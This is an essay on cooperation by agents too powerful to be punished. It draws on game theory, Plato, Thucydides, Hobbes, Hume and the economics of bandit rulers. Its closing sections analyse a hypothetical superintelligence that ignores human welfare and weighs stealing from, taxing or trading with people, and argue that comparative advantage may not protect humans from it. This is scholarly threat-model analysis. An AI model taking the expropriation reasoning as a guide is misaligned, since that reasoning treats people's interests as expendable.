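# Why an agent too powerful to be punished might cooperate, and on what terms: Kantian and game-theoretic answers

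## How punishment sustains cooperation, and what happens without it

Cooperation, in moral philosophy and game theory, is joint action from which every participant can gain. Each participant can usually take the benefit without contributing. The usual explanation of why self-interested agents contribute anyway is that cheating would leave them worse off later, because the others would stop dealing with them, exclude them or retaliate. A loss that others impose on an agent for breaking the terms of cooperation is called a sanction, or punishment. This explanation works only where the others have the power to punish. Hobbes and Hume both considered parties too strong to be punished, and such parties remain a problem for most theories of why anyone cooperates.

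### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model is a game in which two players choose at the same time, without any binding agreement, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Researchers use these payoffs most often, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing their own choice alone.

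Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for the prisoner's dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the two did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, said this was no evidence about what is rational in a single round. A long series is a different game, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Nash also described the strategy that theorists now call grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

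Whether grim trigger deters depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, measures this. It is a number between 0 and 1, and a payoff one round away counts for δ times as much as the same payoff now. (One can also read δ as the probability that there will be another round, and the mathematics barely changes.) Write p for what a defector gets in each round after the other player has turned on it. A player who faces grim trigger and always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 once and p ever after, which sums to 5 + δp/(1 − δ). Multiply both by (1 − δ), and cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δp, or

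δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − p).

In the ordinary game p is 1, because the best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well. The threshold is then 2/4, or 0.5, so a player who values the next round at least half as much as this one will cooperate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an "optional" dilemma with a third move, opting out, whose payoff lies between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If one player can defect and then leave for an alternative that gives 2.5 a round, the other player's threat to defect forever is a much weaker deterrent, and the threshold rises to 2/2.5, or 0.8. If the alternative gives 3, the threshold is 2/2, or 1. No player who discounts the future at all will then cooperate, since defecting gains 2 extra units today and loses nothing afterwards. If the alternative gives more than 3, the defector does better in every round by breaking the arrangement,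 so even a perfectly patient player won't cooperate.

### The folk theorem

The same reasoning extends to other repeated games. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Under the theorem, if the players will keep meeting indefinitely and care enough about the future, any feasible set of payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the worst payoff the others can force on them. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call that worst payoff the player's reservation value. It is what the player still gets by making the best reply when the others choose the actions that hurt the player most. In the game above, it is 1.

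The basic proof uses a general version of grim trigger. Everyone follows the agreed pattern, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its reservation value from then on. If players are patient enough, the endless loss outweighs any gain from a single round. No equilibrium can give a player less than its reservation value, because the player can always secure that much by ignoring the arrangement and making its best reply in every round. But the theorem doesn't guarantee anything above that value, so a player with a reservation value of 1 might end up with 3, or with barely more than 1.

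Punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off too, and a threat that nobody would want to carry out shouldn't deter anyone. Fudenberg and Maskin address this problem by giving players a reason to carry out the punishment. With two players, a defection triggers a fixed number of rounds in which each limits the other's payoff as much as possible, after which they return to cooperating. If either player deviates during those rounds, the punishment starts again. In larger groups, under a technical condition on the available payoffs, those who punished receive a reward afterwards.

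Cooperation is also hard to sustain when players know which round is the last. Nobody punishes in that round, because anyone who fails to punish can't be punished later. Defection in the round before therefore goes unpunished, and by the same reasoning cooperation unravels back to the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that people don't behave much like this until the last few rounds, and theorists have tried various weaker assumptions about rationality. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) assumes that players choose a single probability of following grim trigger and keep to it throughout the game. Full cooperation can then survive a known end, and with the payoffs above three rounds are enough. But if the punished player would still get 3 a round, no number of rounds is enough under the same formula. Weaker assumptions about rationality can therefore solve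 the last-round problem, but they don't help when punishment leaves a player no worse off.

### The unpunishable agent

An agent is unpunishable if others cannot impose a loss on it large enough to outweigh what it gains by defecting. In the dilemma with equal shares, an agent with a reservation value of 3 or more is unpunishable however patient it is. An agent with a reservation value of 2.5 is unpunishable only if its discount factor is below 0.8. Whether an agent is unpunishable therefore depends on its situation, including its patience and the terms on offer, and not only on its physical strength.

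Others may be unable to hurt the agent, or unwilling to make the sacrifices that hurting it would require. The agent may also no longer need them, in which case it loses nothing if they stop cooperating.

Different sanctions have different requirements. Retaliation inflicts harm, so the punisher must be able to reach the target. Exclusion denies the target benefits that a group shares, so the group must control who gets them. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* includes eviction, shunning and ignoring among the forms of exclusion. Withholding trade requires only that a partner stop dealing, so it can be used even against a target whose fortress protects it from retaliation, but it works only if the target wants the trade.

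A medieval ruler who had promised foreign traders safety could seize their goods once they arrived. The traders could rarely attack in return, since fortifications of the period favoured the defender, but they could stay away. Around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged the Maghribi traders, who were Jewish, a tariff of 10 per cent, although Islamic law specified 5 per cent. The traders sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year the ruler dropped the extra charge, as *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* recounts.

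A lone merchant had no such leverage. When trade was large, one merchant's future taxes were worth almost nothing to a ruler, who could gain more by seizing the merchant's goods. Merchants also could not rely on one another to keep an embargo. An embargo makes each remaining trader more valuable, so the ruler has a reason to treat embargo-breakers well, which gives traders a reason to break it. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds arose to solve this problem, because a guild could call an embargo and penalise members who ignored it. On this reading, a guild could punish a ruler whom no single merchant could, even though the ruler's army was the same. This is a model-based interpretation of the historical record, but it fits the puzzling fact that powerful rulers helped to set up guilds that might have been expected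 to bargain against them, since merchants would trade with a ruler they could punish.

The burden of punishing protects the strong in smaller settings too. According to *Both Loved and Feared*, dominant individuals are less likely to be punished for unfair behaviour, and because they have more resources, punishing others takes a smaller share of them. Weaker parties are more likely to be punished, and punishing takes a larger share of what they have. They also risk their other relationships when they punish. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates* describes how good partners who can easily leave may prefer someone less punitive.

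*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) shows how unequal players can be before the threat of losing each other's contributions no longer sustains full cooperation. In the games it studies, players receive a regular income and decide how much to put into a common pot, and their only sanction is to stop contributing. Suppose the pot multiplies contributions by 1.6 and splits the result equally between two players. Each unit contributed returns 0.8 to the contributor, so a player gains 0.2 by withholding a unit and loses 0.8 when the other player withholds one. Full cooperation can then last only if the richer player's income is at most 4δ times the poorer's, where δ is the discount factor, the weight players give the next round relative to the current one. If one player has four-fifths of the total income, the sanction cannot sustain full cooperation at any discount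 factor below 1. Some inequality can help when one player's contributions are more productive than the other's, but too much always ends cooperation in the model.

### Motive and terms

An agent too powerful to be punished raises two questions. The motive question is why it would enter an arrangement and keep to it. The terms question is how the arrangement would divide benefits and burdens, and whether that division would be fair to the weaker parties or only reflect the difference in power.

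A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no agreement, and the surplus is what cooperation produces beyond the sum of the fallbacks. (A fallback can be higher than a reservation value, since retaliation may leave a party worse off than if it had never dealt with the others.) Suppose that in the same dilemma the strong player has a fallback of 3 and the weak player has a fallback of 1. Mutual cooperation yields 6 in total, so the surplus is 2. If each player gets 3, the weak player receives the whole surplus. The strong player gains nothing by agreeing and would gain 2 by cheating.

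The terms can be changed so that the weak player cooperates in every round and the strong player only in every other round. The strong player then averages 4 and the weak player 1.5, so both do better than their fallbacks. If a breach by either returns both to their fallbacks for good, and both have a discount factor of at least 0.85, neither gains by breaking the arrangement. The strong player again has a reason to cooperate, and can even be punished, because it now has something to lose. But the surplus has shrunk from 2 to 1.5, and two-thirds of it goes to the strong player, which was already better off and cooperates half as often. Someone who thinks these terms are unfair has no reason to change their mind just because the strong player now has a motive to cooperate.

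D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) point out in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that one player gets more than the other in most of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows. They tested whether people exploit this in a related game where one role could profit by cooperating only part of the time. When partners could see only that player's last action, none of the 27 people in the role averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. When partners could see how often the player cooperated, 10 of 29 did, and 17 of 29 did in a version where players submitted their strategies in advance. A visible record of cooperating just often enough led partners to keep cooperating, on worse terms for themselves.

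*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants refused to cooperate fully with an extortionate opponent. Their refusal reduced their own payoffs but reduced the extortioner's more, and extortion ended up earning less than generosity. This is reassuring about ordinary partners, but the refusal was itself a sanction, and it would have little effect on an opponent who could do as well elsewhere.

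Cooperative game theory addresses the terms of cooperation but leaves motive aside. It works out which divisions groups could agree on and assumes that their members will do as agreed. Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, complains that this treats cooperation as a "black box". Even a fair division may give an agent that cannot be punished no reason to honour it.

Roemer (2017), an economist at Yale, also criticises the theory of punishment. *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism* calls it a "Ptolemaic attempt" to explain cooperation by something else. Each player in the repeated game still does what is best for itself, taking the others' behaviour as given, and what looks like cooperation results from threats, backed by further threats against those who fail to carry them out. As counterexamples, Roemer notes that many people recycle where nobody can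 see whether they do, and that more people pay their taxes than the small fines and the odds of getting caught would explain. Strikers do sometimes beat up those who cross a picket line, but Roemer thinks such threats may serve to control a minority and may not be why most workers strike. These examples illustrate Roemer's view but don't test it, and a defender of the standard theory could look for hidden sanctions in each. Roemer's alternative is that cooperators take the action they would like everyone to take, a rule that involves no punishment.

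## The view that justice requires roughly equal power

Roemer's agents cooperate without any threat of punishment. On an older view, justice is an arrangement among parties who can hurt or help one another, and it gives a party too powerful for the others to hurt no reason to join. Such a party might still cooperate out of kindness or self-interest, but it wouldn't owe the others cooperation, and those it mistreated couldn't rightly accuse it of injustice.

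### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *The Republic*, the character Glaucon gives an early statement of this view. He doesn't believe it himself and wants Socrates to show him what is wrong with it.

On Glaucon's account, people would most like to wrong others and go unpunished, and they most fear suffering wrongs that they can't avenge. He says that suffering injustice does more harm than committing it does good, so people who have experienced both, and can't commit it without also suffering it, agree to have neither. Justice is this compromise, and Glaucon says that anyone strong enough to resist it "would be mad" to accept it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it corresponds to the 3 that each player gets from mutual cooperation, which is attractive to someone who might otherwise get 0 but not to someone who can be sure of 5.

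Glaucon then tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. Gyges uses it to seduce the queen of Lydia, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon says that if a just person and an unjust person each had such a ring, both would behave the same way.

Glaucon's view is partly a guess about psychology, which one honest ring-wearer would refute. But he also claims that it would be foolish to have the ring and stay honest, and an example of someone doing so wouldn't refute that. He says onlookers would publicly praise a ring-wearer who never touched what belonged to others, because they fear suffering injustice themselves, but would privately think that person an idiot.

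The ring hides Gyges but does not make him stronger. Better detection would make him punishable again, but it would not make a ruler who can rob people openly punishable. Glaucon's perfectly unjust man has strength as well, since he can use courage, money and friends to force his way if his crimes are discovered. To test whether justice is worth having for its own sake, Glaucon compares this man, who has a reputation for perfect justice, with a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be unjust. A defender of justice must then show that the just man is happier, without appealing to reputation or reward.

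### The Athenians at Melos

Thucydides describes a negotiation in which one side was far stronger in the *History of the Peloponnesian War*. In 416 BC Athens, the enemy of Sparta, sent 38 ships and about 3,000 heavy infantry to Melos, an island colony of Sparta that had at first stayed neutral. Thucydides composed the speeches, and nobody knows how closely they follow what the envoys said.

The Athenians refused to discuss whether they deserved their empire or whether Melos had wronged them. They told the Melians that right "is only in question between equals in power". They offered to let Melos keep its territory if it became a tribute-paying ally. Both sides would do better under this agreement than in a siege, because the Melians would survive and Athens would gain a subject without having to destroy it. So the stronger party had a motive to make an agreement, but the terms it offered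 reflected only its power.

The Melians refused, trusting in fortune, the gods and Spartan help. After a siege they surrendered, and the Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 settlers of their own.

The Athenian envoys argued that justice had no bearing on their conquest of Melos, because by a law of nature everyone rules wherever they can, and the Melians would do the same with the same power. Hobbes went further and tried to explain why justice should depend on power.

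### Hobbes on equality and the Foole

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), begins with people who have no government. They differ in strength and intelligence, but their powers are roughly equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plot or by joining with others. *Equality and Unsociability* (2023) notes that this claim covers women as well as men. Because nobody is safe, everybody has a reason to seek peace. Until they establish a common power over themselves, nothing they do to one another is unjust.

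In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant, or binding agreement. He adds that nothing is just or unjust until some power can compel everyone to keep their covenants by threatening a punishment greater than the benefit they expect from breaking them. Nobody can make that threat to an agent too powerful to be punished.

Hobbes applies similar reasoning to the terms of peace. He argues that each person must acknowledge the others as equals, even if nature made them unequal, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This argument gives the weak equal terms only as long as the strong need their agreement, so a party powerful enough to impose its own terms has no need to concede equality.

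In the same chapter, Hobbes also replies to an objector he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them is unjust, but asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable. He is thinking mainly of a crime that wins so much, such as a kingdom, that the criminal can afterwards ignore "the power of other men".

Hobbes confines his answer to cases where the other party has already performed or where some power can enforce performance. He says an act that will foreseeably lead to ruin doesn't become reasonable because luck saves the person who did it. Where there is no common power, nobody can hope to survive without allies. Someone who breaks a covenant shows a willingness to deceive allies, so no group will accept or keep that person except by mistake, and an outcast "perisheth". It isn't reasonable to stake one's life on other people's mistakes. Rebels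 can't reasonably expect to seize a crown either, and if they succeed, they teach others to rebel in the same way.

Hobbes's reply depends on the need for allies. Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma the others expel a defector, which then gets 0 in every later round. An agent facing this penalty will cooperate if its discount factor is at least 0.4. An agent that does as well alone as with others doesn't have this reason to cooperate, so Hobbes's reply fails for it. Gauthier tries to repair the reply by arguing that it is rational to be disposed to keep fair bargains, but he needs a different reason for such an agent to cooperate.

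Hobbes's point about risk still applies to anyone trying to become unpunishable, since the Foole's usurper is vulnerable while plotting and may well fail. An agent that others already cannot punish doesn't face that risk.

Hobbes accepts the implication in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan*. He argues that everyone by nature had a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. People gave up this right for their own safety, because none of them could enforce it. If one man had had irresistible power, he would have had no reason not to rule the rest at his own discretion. Hobbes holds that God has such power, and concludes that God's right to rule, and to afflict even the innocent Job, comes from that power and not from having created human beings. On this argument, irresistible power removes the reason to give up the original right rather than creating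 a new one.

### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of the second *Enquiry* (1751), Hume reaches a similar conclusion without relying on covenants. He argues that justice, by which he mainly means respect for property and promises, exists only because it is useful. Nobody would need property if nature gave everyone all they could want, or binding promises if people cared about others as much as about themselves. At the other extreme, the survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever keeps them alive, and a virtuous man among ruffians may arm himself with anyone's sword.

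Justice is useful between these extremes, where goods are scarce but work can produce more of them, and where people favour themselves but can see the advantage of restraint. Philosophers now call these conditions the circumstances of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, theories that base morality on agreement between self-interested people also require that each party can contribute something or at least threaten disruption, so the standing of animals and severely disabled people is disputed.

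Hume adds that justice requires roughly equal power. He imagines a species of rational creatures living among human beings, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would not owe them justice, and the creatures could own no property. *Hume on Resentment* interprets the equality that justice requires as this ability to make others feel one's resentment.

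Hume also imagines people who can each survive and reproduce alone. Such a being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation, because restraint would serve no purpose for it. So on his account an agent may fall outside justice either because others are too weak to hurt it or because it gains nothing from dealing with them.

Hume applies the test to real cases. He thinks animals are plainly in the position of the weaker creatures. He writes that Europeans in America were "tempted" to think the same of the people they found there, and threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. The wording suggests that he thought they were wrong, but he doesn't explain why. Men, when united, have enough force to keep women in subjection, but Hume thinks women can usually win some men over and break up the alliance. Influence can therefore make up for a lack of force when the strong are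 a group whose members may disagree, but it helps less against a single agent that needs no allies.

Humanity and justice differ mainly in who controls what the weaker party keeps. Hume says that the weaker creatures would keep their possessions only by the stronger party's permission and would have to hand over whatever it wanted, with only its compassion and kindness to restrain it. If the stronger party were kind, they might be better off than many poor citizens under just laws. But if it stopped being kind, they would have no rights to invoke, whereas a property owner has rights even against a neighbour who feels no sympathy.

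Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, argues that duties of humanity needn't be weaker than duties of justice. Drawing on Hume's earlier *Treatise*, Sugden points out that a father's duty to care for his children seems as strict as a duty to repay a debt. Law can also enforce duties of humanity, as it did in eighteenth-century Britain, where local property taxes paid for relief of the destitute. On Sugden's reading of Hume, the two kinds of duty arise from different feelings but don't differ in moral force.

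Sugden also shows how such duties can become part of a cooperative scheme. In his model, workers contribute to help whoever falls sick, and anyone who refuses loses the right to help until they contribute again. The group can also support people who can never contribute, as long as there aren't too many of them, by treating them as always in good standing. Once everyone expects the others to follow this rule, following it is in each contributor's interest.

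That would protect Hume's weaker creatures if the strong were numerous and relied on one another. But the contributors follow the rule because they may fall sick themselves. An agent that will never need help has nothing to lose by refusing to help others, so its treatment of the weak would still depend on its kindness.

### Explaining behaviour and justifying it

Explaining what powerful people do, or why societies have rules of justice, doesn't show that the powerful may do as they like. Leibniz raised a related difficulty for Thrasymachus, another character in *The Republic*, who defines justice as whatever pleases the most powerful. *Leibniz on Justice as a Common Concept* (2006) describes Leibniz's example of a powerful judge and a powerless one who make the same judgement. Thrasymachus's definition would make the powerful judge's decision just because of who made it, but would give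 no such reason to call the other judge's identical decision just.

In a reply to a bishop about free will, Hobbes writes in *The English works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury* that irresistible power "justifies all actions, really and properly, in whomsoever it be found", but that "less power does not". Athens could not have used this defence at Melos, because its power was not irresistible. However, Hobbes also thinks that nothing is unjust between enemies with no common power over them.

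Hobbes's argument justifies less than it first seems to, because by a right he means only a liberty, the absence of any obligation to act otherwise. He also holds that nobody can give up the right to resist a violent attack. So an irresistible ruler does no injustice by ruling, but its subjects can also fight back without injustice.

A defender of Hobbes can say that no stronger justification is available, because a reason must be able to move the agent it applies to, and Hobbes thinks people's voluntary acts always aim at some good to themselves. Much of the argument depends on that premise, and anyone who thinks reasons can have another source will reject it.

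Broken promises are harder for Hobbes to deal with. Suppose an unpunishable agent makes a covenant, accepts what the weaker party provides and then refuses to do its part. This fits Hobbes's definition of injustice, but his argument that injustice is unreasonable depends on the need for allies. He could say that the agent acts unjustly but has no reason not to, or that irresistible power excuses even this. His claim that such power justifies all actions points to the second answer, which is hard to believe in such a plain case of cheating.

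Hume's defenders can reply that he was not trying to justify justice in this sense. Sugden reads the *Treatise* as a work of psychology, in which moral obligation consists in feelings of approval and disapproval. On this reading, self-interest explains how rules of justice first arise, and sympathy with the public interest explains why people come to regard breaking them as wrong. This answers the objection but weakens the case for exempting an unpunishable agent from justice. If obligation consists in such feelings, people who see a powerful agent mistreat the weak can condemn it as strongly as they would a theft. Whether they call the offence inhumane or unjust matters less, and neither judgment will change the behaviour of an agent that has no sympathy.

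### Whether power lasts

Power is rarely secure. The Melians told the Athenians that preserving appeals to fairness was in Athens's own interest, because Athens might one day need to make such appeals and its fall would bring terrible vengeance. Athens lost the war twelve years later. Hobbes himself, in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, describes "natural punishments" that follow from people's own conduct, such as the violence of enemies after injustice and rebellion after negligent government. Nobody can foresee where such a chain of consequences will end.

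Hobbes's defenders can accept this, since he says that only God has irresistible power. If a ruler may fall, others may still be able to punish it, and the usual reasons for keeping covenants apply. That narrows the range of agents the view applies to, perhaps to none that has yet existed, but it doesn't show that justice would give a truly unpunishable agent a reason to cooperate.

Hume's defenders can add that justice expands as people find more use for one another, first within families, then within societies and eventually between them. The same reasoning implies that a group could lose its claim to justice if it lost its power and stopped being useful.

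Insecurity does not always encourage restraint either. Hobbes says that the most reasonable protection against others is to subdue as many of them as possible, until nobody left is strong enough to be a danger. The Athenians reasoned in much the same way when Melos offered them friendship and asked to stay neutral. They said that they feared their own subjects more than Sparta, and that those subjects would see a neutral Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness. Their fear of future punishment therefore gave them a reason to attack.

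## The view that self-interest restrains even an unpunishable agent

When Athens offered to spare Melos in return for yearly tribute, it had a selfish reason, since a ruined city could pay nothing. Economists have generalized this reasoning. A strong party that wants what the weak produce loses by ruining them, so it may restrain itself even if it feels no kindness and fears no punishment. A different argument concerns the strong party's own safety. However strong an agent is, it may one day meet a stronger one, which might treat it as it treated the weak. Neither argument requires the strong to care about justice, so both could in principle give a reason for restraint to the agents that Hobbes and Hume left outside justice.

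### Stationary bandits

Warlords controlled much of China in the 1920s. They taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress roaming bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asks why anyone would prefer a thief who stays to one who moves on.

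Bandits passing through take everything, because whatever they leave will go to the next bandits. People who expect such raids produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect every year. Such a ruler takes only part of what people produce, so that they have a reason to keep producing. The ruler also gains by stopping people from killing one another, and by paying for other public goods that raise taxable income enough to justify the expense.

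Olson calls this stake in other people's output an "encompassing interest", and measures it by the share of any extra income the ruler collects. A ruler who collects a third of all income will spend on public goods until the last dollar spent adds only three dollars to national income, because the ruler's share of that is one dollar. A project that returns two dollars for each dollar spent would benefit the country, but the ruler won't pay for it. Even so, Olson thinks people gain enormously when such a ruler replaces anarchy, and compares the ruler to a rancher who guards and waters the cattle.

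The restraint depends on how far ahead the ruler looks. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. Olson notes that monarchs and dictators have confiscated property, repudiated debts and debased their coinage countless times, and suggests that subjects had good reason to want their king to live long.

Olson's ruler behaves much like a business that maximises profit. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) points out that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits too. Both ruled for decades, yet millions of their subjects died in famines that their policies helped to cause. Olson could reply that rulers want more than revenue, and he does mention their desire for military power, prestige and territory. But then an encompassing interest protects people only where their welfare serves what the ruler wants.

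### A superintelligence that can trade or steal

An artificial agent might come closer to Olson's assumption than a human dictator does. Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that an agent with any goal does better by pursuing it at the lowest cost. Thompson imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc that people own, and it can either buy it or steal it. Thompson then weakens the people's position step by step.

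At the start, people can take back stolen zinc and punish the superintelligence, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity. Punishing takes resources, so they do it only if they would lose less by punishing the theft than by letting it pass. The superintelligence anticipates this, so it buys the zinc if people would punish theft and steals it if they wouldn't.

Thompson next supposes that the superintelligence is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong rivals control neighbouring areas. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The superintelligence can now also skim, which means taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people prefer to stay. If it ever steals everything it can, they leave for good.

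Write S for what it gains from stealing in the first period, T for what it gains from skimming in each period, and s for what it can still take in each later period after people have moved. As before, δ is the discount factor. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiply both by (1 − δ), and skimming is at least as good when T ≥ S(1 − δ) + δs, or

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

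If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the threshold discount factor is 4/8, or 0.5. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values skimming at 60 and stealing at 28, so it skims. At 0.3, the values are about 8.6 and 10.9, so it steals.

This is the grim-trigger condition from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in different notation. The superintelligence can ignore fines and force, but if it steals, people can leave, which reduces its income from 6 to 2 in every later period. A patient agent in this position is therefore still punishable. The threat also depends on Thompson's assumption that a rival would take less from the newcomers than the local superintelligence took when it stole, perhaps because the rival needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If rivals colluded or took just as much, people would have no reason to leave.

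In Thompson's next case, one superintelligence dominates and people have nowhere else to go. It can still steal everything or take a moderate amount each period, which Thompson now calls taxing. Stealing everything still reduces its later income, this time because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. The condition for taxing is the same as before, so with the same numbers the superintelligence taxes if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Its loss from stealing follows from the ruin it causes, without anyone deciding to punish it, as Olson's argument requires if it is to restrain an agent that really is unpunishable.

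The more the weak would still produce after being robbed, the less the strong agent's self-interest protects them. If they produced enough after a theft to make s 5, the threshold would rise to 4/5, or 0.8. If s were 6, even an agent that valued the future almost as much as the present would steal.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan, and warns that designing AI systems to care only about the near future could backfire by encouraging theft. But even a patient superintelligence might steal if it expected to stop needing people. Suppose a superintelligence has a discount factor of 0.95, but each period there is an even chance that it builds machines to replace people and never needs their zinc again. Its effective discount factor for zinc from people is then 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, which is below the threshold. A superintelligence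 that expected a rival to overthrow it would have a similar reason to steal early.

The superintelligence never trades in either case, because Thompson gives trade a lower payoff than stealing, skimming or taxing, and even a lower payoff than taking what is left after a theft. Thompson explains that taxing doesn't require paying anyone, which is a good reason to prefer it if people produce the same amount either way. But people often produce more when they are paid. If paying for zinc raised output enough to make trade worth 7 a period, the superintelligence would prefer trading to taxing at any discount factor. Its never trading is therefore an assumption about payoffs and doesn't follow from its strength.

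### Payment in advance

Unlike Olson's ruler, who stays to collect, many robbers move on. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) studies west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century, where caravans of armed middlemen travelled inland to obtain ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people, controlled the supply of guns to the villages, and could rob a village and leave before anyone caught it. Medieval merchants could stay away from a ruler who robbed them, but these villagers could not move out of the caravans' way, so a boycott would not have protected them.

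The villagers protected themselves by keeping little in store and asking for payment in advance. They left rubber in the forest and ivory on the elephant until a caravan had paid. Suppose trade is worth 5 to a caravan, staying at home is worth 3, and robbing a village that has almost nothing is worth less than 3 after the expense of the journey. A caravan that pays now and collects later values the trade at 5δ, where δ is its discount factor, so it trades if δ is above 3/5 and otherwise stays at home.

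The villagers could have taken the payment and produced nothing, but the caravan would then have come back and seized whatever they had. The same strength that made the caravan dangerous therefore made the villagers' promises believable. The caravan also could not easily take its payment back, because the villagers soon used up goods such as tobacco and alcohol.

Leeson draws on the reports of about 20 European travellers, who rarely mention such credit in the first half of the century, when caravans came largely for slaves. They often mention it after the abolition of the slave trade in Angola in 1836, as ivory, rubber and wax became more important. Leeson's theory predicts this change, because people could keep rubber out of robbers' reach by not collecting it, but had no similar way to avoid being captured themselves. The evidence is only suggestive, since buyers might pay in advance for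 goods that take months to gather even if nobody feared robbery. Credit was also not always peaceful, and one trader took ten men and ten goats when a chief could not repay him.

Villages whose wealth consisted of livestock and slaves were in more danger. If robbing such a village were worth 4, a caravan would trade only if its discount factor were above 0.8. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.7 would pay rubber gatherers in advance and rob herders. These villages demanded tribute before they would trade. Impatient caravans ignored the demand, but patient ones were willing to pay, and their tribute helped compensate villages for what the others stole.

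Thompson applies Leeson's model to the last case, which the paper presents as the bleakest. In this case, a superintelligence has a single opportunity to take from people and no stake in what happens to them afterwards. People produce only enough to live on until the superintelligence pays them in advance to produce more. It does so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery, and otherwise ignores them. Thompson assumes that stealing what little they have isn't worth the effort.

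The paper says that people's welfare gets worse at each step. Its own payoffs don't bear this out.

| Situation | Outcome if the superintelligence is patient | Outcome if it is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| People can credibly punish it | It trades | It trades |
| People can flee to rivals | It takes a moderate amount each period | It takes everything once, and a rival then takes less |
| People cannot flee | It takes a moderate amount each period | It takes everything it can each period |
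| People produce only after payment | It trades | It ignores them, and they live at subsistence |

People fare worse under a monopolist than among rivals if the superintelligence is impatient, but their payoffs don't distinguish the two cases if it is patient. Payment in advance and credible punishment both lead to trade, which gives people their highest payoff. Even subsistence is better for people in that game than having their zinc stolen. These comparisons call for some caution, because a payoff from one encounter is not directly comparable with a stream of payoffs over many periods. Still, the superintelligence robs people in no outcome of the supposedly bleakest case.

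People do better in that case because Thompson lets them decide what to produce before the superintelligence acts, whereas under the monopolist they have no choices. If they could refuse to work until paid, a patient monopolist might have to trade with them. If a superintelligence in a single encounter could force people to work, they could no longer protect themselves by withholding production. In these models, therefore, the weak party's control over its own labour matters more than the other party's strength or how long it stays.

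### When the strong need nothing from the weak

All of these restraints assume that people make something the strong party wants and can't get on better terms elsewhere. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. A superintelligence might produce zinc more efficiently than people do, but it could gain more by spending its time on engineering, so it would leave zinc production to them.

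In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) accepts the principle but denies that it protects the weak. He illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both gain.

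Freedonia gains one hour by trading. If seizing Sylvania's land would save it two hours, even after counting the effort of seizing it, Freedonia would do better to take the land. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but not that it is better than conquest. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans in the Americas could sometimes gain more from the land than from trading with the people who lived on it, and that once cars had replaced horses, it was not always worth feeding the horses.

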